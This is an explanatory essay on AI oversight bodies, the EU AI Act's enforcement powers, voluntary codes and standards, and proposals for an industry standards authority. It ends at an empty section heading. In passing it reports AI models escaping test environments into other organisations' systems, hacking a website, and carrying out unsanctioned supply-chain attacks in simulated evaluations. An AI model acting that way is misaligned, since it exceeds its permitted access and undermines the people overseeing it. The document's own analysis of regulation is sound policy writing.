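# Whether AI oversight bodies and standards change what AI companies do and answer their critics

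## What AI oversight bodies, voluntary codes and technical standards are

AI oversight means checking the companies that build and sell artificial intelligence, and it is done by people outside the teams that make the products. Governments do some of it through regulators and testing institutes. AI companies pay for some of it themselves, and research charities and campaign groups also do some. To judge a company, they all need a law, a set of promises the company has signed, or a technical standard, which is a published document on how to build, test or manage something.

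Most of these arrangements are new. The European Union published its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. Only part of the law applies so far, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. Britain has had a state testing institute since November 2023 but has no comparable law. People therefore have only short records to draw on when they argue about whether oversight changes what AI companies do, and whether it answers the companies' critics or merely quiets them.

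### Five kinds of oversight body

An oversight body, or watchdog, is any organisation that checks AI companies from outside their product teams. These bodies differ in who sets them up and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

A *statutory regulator* gets its powers from a law. One example is the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The EU AI Act's rules on those models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

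A *state testing institute* employs technical staff to examine AI models but cannot punish anyone. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes Britain's AISI as the national body for researching advanced AI and evaluating models. AISI concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

An industry can also police itself through a *self-regulatory organisation*, a body it runs or funds to make and apply rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. AI has only partial examples. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and charities and universities have since joined. The Partnership publishes recommended practices, but members face no penalty for ignoring them. A proposed industry standards authority would go further.

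Some companies set up a *company-appointed board*. In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, turned its Safety and Security Committee into what it called an independent board committee, with authority to delay a model's release.

The last category is *outside groups*, which neither the state nor the companies control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is typical. It has no legal powers and works by investigating, publishing and persuading.

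An oversight body's type does not determine its power, and a body may be powerful without being independent, or the reverse. OpenAI's committee can hold back a model, but OpenAI chose its members. AISI cannot hold back a model, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no say over who works there.

### Five powers, from asking to blocking

The powers of oversight bodies, from weakest to strongest, are to ask, publish, inspect, fine and block a release. The EU's AI Act contains a version of nearly all of them, so its wording shows how they work.

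Companies can usually decline to answer questions from outsiders, but a regulator can back its questions with fines. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, a Commission request to the maker of a general-purpose model must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has begun asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

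To *publish* is to make a finding available for customers, journalists and legislators to use. On 28 September 2026, AISI released an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target through software the target relies on. British law did not oblige OpenAI to respond, so any pressure from the finding came through the people who read it.

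To *inspect* is to examine the system itself rather than rely on the company's account of it. It matters whether the inspector has a legal right to do this or needs the company's permission. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This was an inspection, but Anthropic could have refused it. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, defended the voluntary system that August without ruling out a law, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported.

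*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the right to evaluate a model, but only if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if it is investigating an EU-wide risk. The Commission may then require access to the model, including its source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The Commission can enforce these demands with fines. Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million risks up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side.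 The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

To *block* a model is to keep it off the market or remove it. *Article 93* of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the penalty under the Act is the fine in Article 101. Before any fine, the company can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding. Medicines regulators hold a stronger form of this power. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, explains that in Britain a company may sell a new drug only after the regulator has judged it safe and effective. Under the AI Act, a company may release a general-purpose model without the Commission's prior approval.

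This ranking is by legal force, not by how much each power affects companies. A company with billions in revenue could easily lose more money from a published finding that drives away large customers than from a modest fine.

### Laws, codes, standards, audits and certificates

Newspapers often use these words loosely. Their meanings are distinct:

| Term | Meaning | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
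| Law | Rules that a government imposes and can enforce | The EU's AI Act |
| Voluntary code | Promises that companies choose to sign and that no law makes them keep | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Technical standard | A published document, agreed in a committee, on how to build, test or manage something | ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation |
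| Audit | An examination of a company or its AI system against stated criteria, by staff or by outsiders | A check of whether a company follows its own safety procedures |
| Certification | A written statement by an outside body that a company or product meets a standard | A certificate that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001 |

These categories overlap in practice, because a law can give some legal effect to a document that nobody has to follow. Article 101 does this in a small way for codes of practice by requiring the Commission to take into account the commitments a company made under a code when it sets a fine. Signing a code is still voluntary, but it can affect how much a company is later fined.

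The effect on standards is much larger. EU laws commonly state what a product must achieve and leave the engineering detail to others. The AI Act, for instance, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to run a documented quality management system, meaning the internal procedures by which a company controls and checks its work. BSI, Britain's national standards body, points out that the Act does not define such a system in detail. So the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that does, and a joint committee of experts drafted it.

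A *harmonised standard* is a standard written at the European Commission's request to spell out a law's requirements. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this *presumption of conformity* as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that the system does not comply.

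A company may still ignore the standard and comply in some other way, but it must then build its own case that its methods satisfy the law and persuade a regulator who already has the standard as a benchmark. Most legal departments will prefer to follow the standard, so it becomes the usual way to comply with the law even though it is voluntary.

The first standard to go through this process for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July with the words "This standard changes everything." Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July 2026, and that the Commission's decision citing it brought it into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Companies that followed EN 18286 before that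 date did the same work but could not yet claim the presumption of conformity.

The presumption also covers only the standard's subject. EN 18286 deals with how a company organises itself, so even a company with faultless quality procedures gains no presumption that its product is accurate. The Commission has requested separate standards on accuracy, robustness, data quality, human oversight and other matters. A company also cannot use the older ISO/IEC 42001 in place of EN 18286, because in the Commission's view its goals and definitions do not match what the Act requires.

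The word "audit" covers just as wide a range of practices. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides auditing into three steps: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Each step may be done by the developer's own staff, by outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, or by outsiders independent of the developer. In the nine American auditing regimes the paper compares, public bodies took a larger part where the possible harm to others was greater and the information more sensitive. Aviation authorities are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors. The comparison does not measure whether the audits work, though the paper cites earlier research in which private auditors with conflicts of interest did poor work. Saying that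 a company "passed an audit" therefore means little unless one knows who chose the criteria, gathered the evidence and paid for the audit.

### Four levels of change in a company

Oversight can change a company at four levels: what it says, what procedures it adopts, what its product does, and how much harm follows. A company can change at one level without changing at the others, as an invented example shows. CEN-CENELEC lists hiring among the main examples of high-risk AI, so suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications. An employer receives 1,000 applications for 20 posts. The tool rejects 90 of the 300 qualified applicants, mostly because it gives low scores to people who have taken time out of work.

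After complaints, the company signs a code and publishes a pledge of fair hiring, but it keeps using the same software, which still rejects 90 qualified people.

Next the company changes its *procedures*. It adopts a quality management standard, makes a manager responsible for fairness, keeps records and tests the tool every three months. An auditor confirms all this, and the company receives an accurate certificate. The tests may well reveal the 90 rejections, but the number stays at 90 until somebody decides it is too high and pays engineers to lower it.

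Suppose somebody does, and the engineers retrain the model, cutting wrongful rejections from 90 to 30. The *product* now behaves differently, and an inspector with access to it could confirm the improvement.

Whether *harm* decreases depends on people who don't work for the software company. The employer now has 60 more qualified candidates and may raise the pass mark, which would shut many of them out again. Or its interviewers may reject the same applicants for the same career gaps. The result also depends on how harm is defined. With 20 posts to fill, a better tool can change who is hired but not how many. Someone who counts lost interviews as the harm may therefore find a large improvement even if someone who counts lost jobs finds none.

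Change can also skip levels. If the employer stops using the tool, the harm it caused ends even though the software company has not changed its promises, procedures or product.

Each level needs its own evidence, which gets harder to obtain from one level to the next. The pledge is on the company's website, and the procedures are in documents that an auditor can read. Checking the product's behaviour requires a test. Checking for harm requires records of what happened to applicants, which the employer holds and the software company may never see. Smakman and Davies make the related point that assurances about an AI system in one setting may reveal little about how it performs in another. They therefore recommend monitoring after sale, but concede that some other industries have not done it particularly well.

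### Two ways to silence a critic

Suppose that rejected applicants and a campaign group publicly criticise the hiring tool for a year, then stop. One explanation is that the company *satisfied* them by repairing the tool so that qualified people got interviews. The other is that somebody *suppressed* them by making it difficult or impossible for them to speak. The company might have threatened to sue the researcher who tested the tool, closed the account she used for testing, or made departing engineers sign a promise not to criticise it. A government can also suppress critics, for example by withdrawing a group's funding.

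Oversight bodies can help to satisfy critics, for example by ordering a repair, or to suppress them, for example by requiring secrecy from everyone who uses a complaints procedure.

A count of complaints cannot distinguish the two, since it falls in both cases. Telling them apart also requires knowing whether the product or the harm changed, and whether the critics suffered for speaking out. Sometimes complaints fall though neither happened, because campaigners run out of money, newspapers stop covering the issue, or a well-written pledge reassures people while the tool keeps rejecting the same 90 applicants.

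Critics may keep objecting after they get what they asked for, because fixing one problem can expose another. In a July 2026 publication, the Ada Lovelace Institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, as MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported, but objected that AISI still depended on companies' cooperation. The institute asked for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over their models for testing.

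## The case for self-regulation by the AI industry

The regulator that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants would require legislation and engineers able to run it. Supporters of self-regulation doubt that governments will pass the law or hire the engineers in time, particularly in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. They want the companies to write common rules and start applying them now, but disagree about how much power a government agency should have over the arrangement.

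### Expertise, speed and a stalled Congress

The people who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that build them. Those companies also control the large numbers of specialised chips needed for thorough testing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, concluded in a July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that industry would probably have to provide most of the money for a testing body, so that it could hire "world-class technical talent" and pay for computing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Donald Trump, who opposes new federal AI legislation, told reporters that September that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models.

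The US government's difficulty in staffing its own AI testing body lends some support to the case for self-regulation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Most people with experience of frontier models got it at a frontier company, so a government that rejects people for having worked at one has few candidates left.

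The argument from expertise has a limit, which at least one AI company concedes. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists things that only the federal government has, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. An AI company may know best how its model works but still be unable to judge how much the model would help someone build a weapon, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret.

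Supporters also argue that an industry body can revise its rules faster than a legislature. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first and dropping those that models have outgrown. The EU's AI Act will have taken about four years to go from publication to full effect, enough time for about sixteen such updates. This comparison slightly overstates the industry body's advantage, since European committees can revise a technical standard without reopening the law. But American politicians complain of the same problem. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI, Duball reported.

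Johnson also called consensus on a law "elusive", and many American supporters of self-regulation find this decisive. If Congress will not act, the alternatives are no common rules or rules improvised by the White House. Companies experienced such improvisation in June 2026, when an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hoping to avoid a similar order, OpenAI agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners vetted by the government. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies' support for predictable rules is easier to believe when they have a selfish reason to want them, such as fear of sudden orders.

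### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

Hassabis's essay proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who publish models for anyone to download. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority, and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026.

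The body would first choose a set of tests and a score that marks a model as "frontier-class". Any company with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab", while start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Frontier Labs would voluntarily hand over each new model for review up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could submit its model the day before launch and still comply with the wording.

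The body's staff would then test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, tried to bypass its safety restrictions, or showed signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories would take part in tests that involved national security. The companies would help design the tests at first. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer.

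Hassabis also wants companies to follow certain practices between tests, such as publishing technical details of each model, vetting key staff and paying for safety research. In a serious emergency, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs.

The voluntary stage is meant to be temporary. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States, wherever its developer is based. The essay gives no date for this and does not specify who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs the safety research organisation LawZero, objected to this gap. Kahn quotes him accepting the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but asking for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits.

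Most of the industry's leaders were more supportive. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. But the leaders disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans of three company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the start. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, to certify companies and countries. Only Hassabis proposed starting with a voluntary body funded by the industry.

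### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's main jobs as writing and enforcing rules, monitoring the markets daily for manipulation and insider trading, licensing people who sell securities, and resolving disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

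FINRA's power starts with mandatory membership. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot resign and keep trading with customers.

FINRA drafts the rules and submits them to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's staff examine member firms and can demand records and testimony. A firm that refuses risks losing its membership.

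When FINRA's staff find a violation, they can bring a disciplinary case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry. The firm may appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can punish it for failing to enforce the rules.

The fines work because a broker that doesn't pay can be expelled. Congress made membership compulsory, so an expelled broker loses its public customers. If membership were optional, a broker facing a large fine could leave instead of paying.

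Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. According to Kahn, Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to warn investors about high-risk firms by labelling them "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. Using public records of complaints and disciplinary events, SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, but bias alone would not easily explain the difference.

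A technology executive quoted by 葉 (2026), in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術*, thinks the nuclear industry offers a better precedent. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff and members review one another's plants. The executive reasons that companies police each other well when they share a catastrophic risk. A disaster at one plant can turn the public against all of them, and an AI disaster might do the same to AI companies. However, nuclear operators also answer to a federal regulator that can shut a plant down, so their institute has never had to rely on peer pressure alone.

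Three policy researchers, including Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, examined how well the FINRA model would transfer to AI. A Chinese digest of their article, 虎嗅网's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), lists five unsolved problems for such a body, which are staying independent of the companies that fund it, handling secrets, gaining acceptance abroad, securing both legal access to models and enough public experts, and working with immature AI tests. Secrets are a new problem because brokers' records have never been of value to spies, whereas an AI examiner may discover a working method of attack and would need a secure way to pass it to the government. The researchers do not want these problems to delay regulation, but they want designers to solve them at the start so that the new body does not become the industry's in-house certification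 department.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The proposal quickly found support in Washington. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an AI body under the SEC, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the idea. The SEC was a natural choice because, as Kahn explained, it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. But Congress wrote that authority for securities markets, and it is far from clear that it would cover AI models.

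The government then stepped back from the plan. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. Congress, occupied with the November elections, was also moving slowly.

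Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and credited Hassabis with the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

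According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how companies report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the growing amount of testing and wanted the authority to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the testing.

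In late September 2026 the authority was still a working group with a list of possible leaders. Candidates for the senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded the independent model-testing organisation METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached some people on the list.

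Membership was also unsettled. The working group did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open-source models, although their models could come under the standards later if they reached the capability threshold. The authority would set that threshold, so the founding companies would help decide which competitors to examine. The head of the Canadian company Cohere has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

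The largest gap in the September plan is enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the companies had not said what powers the authority would have. The table compares the plan with Hassabis's original proposal and FINRA.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
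| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary at first | Undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Presumably the companies |
| Rules | FINRA drafts them and the SEC approves them | The body sets the tests, with the companies' help at first | The authority would write the standards |
| Checks | Examiners can demand records and testimony | The body tests models before release | Outside testers and accredited auditors; the authority's own testing is undecided |
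| Penalty | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | None announced |
| Supervisor | The SEC, a federal agency | The federal government | None |

The authority resembles FINRA only in being private and writing rules for its industry, which is true of any trade association. FINRA also has compulsory membership, penalties and a supervisor, all of which come from Congress or a federal agency. The September plan had none of these. Customers could supply some pressure instead. A bank or hospital might refuse to buy a model that an accredited auditor had not checked, and an insurer might charge more to cover it. But this pressure would depend on buyers caring about the same risks as the authority. A hospital wants a model that gives correct answers about patients and may have little interest in whether it could help an attacker break into a power company.

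Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, in 2023. 李 reported that a person who had been involved in its work did not expect much from a new body. The person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an institution, which may not solve the problem.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories included Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a new body with government backing.

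The accord consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through its four layers of control, which companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop the model from breaking into other computer systems.
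2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer responds to recent failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. If this happens again at a company that has fully adopted the accord, the monitoring software should raise an alarm, and the internal team should check that it did. If both fail, the outside auditor may notice, and would then tell the board committee, which can order a repair. If the committee prefers to release the model on time, the accord provides no further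 step, because none of the four layers involves a government agency or requires anyone to publish the auditor's report.

The accord also has no penalty for violations. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to follow them in the meantime.

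The signatories and their allies disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as a declaration that the job was done.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington that generally opposes regulation, gave the accord a qualified welcome. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

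Supporters can fairly reply that the accord and the Standards Authority complement each other. The accord promises an independent audit without establishing what a competent audit involves or who is fit to perform one, and the authority would work out both. An accredited auditor applying a published standard could embarrass a company that fell short, if the results were public.

### Gadinis's case for a standard and auditors

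In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), published before the accord, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a different case for keeping the government at a distance. He argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. An AI regulator would therefore work for a president who could dismiss its head at will. The objection applies equally to a FINRA for AI, because the official supervising it would also work for the president.

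Gadinis then argues that AI companies already govern themselves more than most people realise. Every major laboratory publishes a safety framework listing the capabilities that would stop a launch. METR spent a month in spring 2026 examining unreleased models at four laboratories. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses of its technology since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In his view, the EU's AI Act largely copied the system the companies had built.

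The companies cannot, by themselves, give outsiders a reason to believe them. OpenAI designed its non-profit board as a check on its chief executive, and the board collapsed when it tried to act as one. Gadinis concludes that AI needs a written standard and a profession of auditors who verify that each company has followed it.

His model is accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies founded a committee in London to write international accounting standards, which they ran as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. In 2001 a board replaced it, with full-time members who had left their firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto board appointments but has had no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now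 require companies to use the standards. This arrangement gives governments a say in who writes the rules without letting any single president write them.

The history is better evidence for independence than for doing without the state. The reform of 2001 happened because the SEC withheld something the accountants wanted, and the standards matter because governments require companies to use them. The auditors needed supervision too. They had largely regulated themselves until 2002, when Congress responded to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom by creating a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Some of Gadinis's AI examples also involve the state. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days, and one of the outside testers he cites is the British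 government's AISI. His design would probably need at least one government to require AI companies to follow the standard, even if no government wrote it.

### When a promise costs money

Many of the practices Gadinis lists cost companies little. A company can publish a framework or invite an evaluator in for a month without losing a customer, so these practices don't show how it would act when safety and revenue conflict. Two of his cases are stronger evidence. Microsoft turned down business when it refused the police cameras. Anthropic gave up sales from April to July 2026, when it let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use Mythos.

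OpenAI is a counterexample. On the day its president signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. People inside the company had seen a danger and reported it, which is what the accord's first two layers are for, but executives with the authority to heed them chose not to.

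AI companies have signed voluntary commitments at the White House since 2023, so their conduct can be compared with what they promised. The comparison has to focus on times when a rival is about to launch, a test has gone badly and keeping a promise means a delay. The accord's lack of a penalty matters little if companies usually keep their promises at those times. If they keep them only when it is easy, the Standards Authority will need the compulsory membership and threat of expulsion that make brokers obey FINRA.

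## The case for binding law and a regulator with powers

Supporters of binding law expect AI companies to break safety promises that become expensive, even ones their leaders sincerely meant, because competition alone can push them to. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Democratic congresswoman says that "no industry gets to police itself". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, draws the same lesson from social media, writing that Congress failed when it left those companies to regulate themselves.

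### Why two careful companies may both cut corners

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, are about to launch similar AI models. Each can either spend €10 million and three more months on safety testing or cut corners and launch now. If they launch at the same time, each earns €70 million from customers. If one launches first, it takes €30 million of business from the other. Each company that cuts corners also creates a risk of an accident that would scare customers away from both, and that risk costs each of them €20 million on average.

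The table shows what the companies earn after these costs, in millions of euros.

| | Birch takes care | Birch cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder takes care** | Alder 60, Birch 60 | Alder 10, Birch 80 |
| **Alder cuts corners** | Alder 80, Birch 10 | Alder 30, Birch 30 |

If both take care, each earns 70 − 10 = 60. If only Alder cuts corners, it earns 70 + 30 − 20 = 80, while Birch earns 70 − 30 − 10 − 20 = 10. If both cut corners, neither launches first, and each earns 70 − 20 − 20 = 30.

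Alder therefore earns €20 million more by cutting corners whatever Birch does: 80 instead of 60 if Birch takes care, and 30 instead of 10 if it doesn't. Birch faces the same choice. So both cut corners and earn 30, although each would earn 60 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can promise each other to take care, but each would still earn more by breaking the promise.

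Now suppose a law fines companies that cut corners an average of €25 million. Against a careful rival, a company then earns €55 million by cutting corners and €60 million by taking care. Against a careless rival, it earns €5 million by cutting corners and €10 million by taking care. Both companies therefore take care, neither pays a fine, and each earns twice as much as before. So a company can sincerely want a law that binds it and its rivals, and still cut corners until that law takes effect.

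Real companies launch many models, which gives them a reason to keep their word. If Alder cheats today, Birch can stop taking care at every later launch, and both will then earn only 30 per launch. Suppose each launch matters half as much to the companies as the one before. Keeping the promise is then worth 60 + 30 + 15 and so on, or 120 in total. Cheating is worth 80 now plus a total of 30 from all later launches, or 110, so the companies keep the promise. If each launch matters only a quarter as much as the one before, keeping the promise is worth 80 and cheating is worth 90, so they break it.

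Some people in AI have reason to give the future that little weight. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. An executive who agrees may think that the next launch will decide the race.

Retaliation also works only if a company notices that its rival has cheated. In May 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into a German website. Irwin (2026) recounts in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the public learned of it in September, weeks after OpenAI officials did. A rival probably could not have responded before then, because it would not have known about the hack.

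The example also depends on how much of an accident's cost falls on the company that causes it. Alder's own carelessness costs it €20 million. If that figure rose above €40 million, cutting corners would no longer be profitable, and the promise would hold without a regulator. One way to raise it is to make companies legally liable for the harm their models do to other people.

### When obeying the rules pays

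A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when:

cost of complying < (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + expected loss of reputation

The chance of a penalty is the chance that a regulator both discovers the violation and proves it. Alder's cost of complying is the €20 million it gives up by taking care. Assume that cutting corners would cost Alder €4 million in reputation and that its annual turnover is €1 billion. The maximum fine under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act would be 3% of that turnover, or €30 million.

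| Chance of the maximum fine | Average fine | Fine plus reputation | What Alder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a voluntary code) | €0 | €4 million | Cuts corners |
| 10% | €3 million | €7 million | Cuts corners |
| 50% | €15 million | €19 million | Cuts corners |
| 60% | €18 million | €22 million | Takes care |

Alder takes care only if the chance of the maximum fine is above about 53%, which would be high for any regulator. A voluntary code carries no fine, so Alder's only reason to take care would be its reputation.

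A company ten times Alder's size risks a fine ten times as large, but it may also gain ten times as much from an early launch. The gain therefore has to be compared with turnover. The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about eleven days' revenue. If launching three months early adds more profit than that, the company still gains even if it is certain to receive the maximum fine, unless the damage to its reputation cancels the remaining profit.

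Binding law that relies mainly on fines has a weakness, because a company may gain more by launching early than it expects to lose in penalties. Inspectors and protected whistleblowers can raise the chance of a penalty. A power to block releases does more, because a company that cannot launch early gains nothing by skipping the tests. The EU's power is weaker, since a company that refuses to withdraw a model faces the same capped fine.

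### Persuasion with a threat behind it

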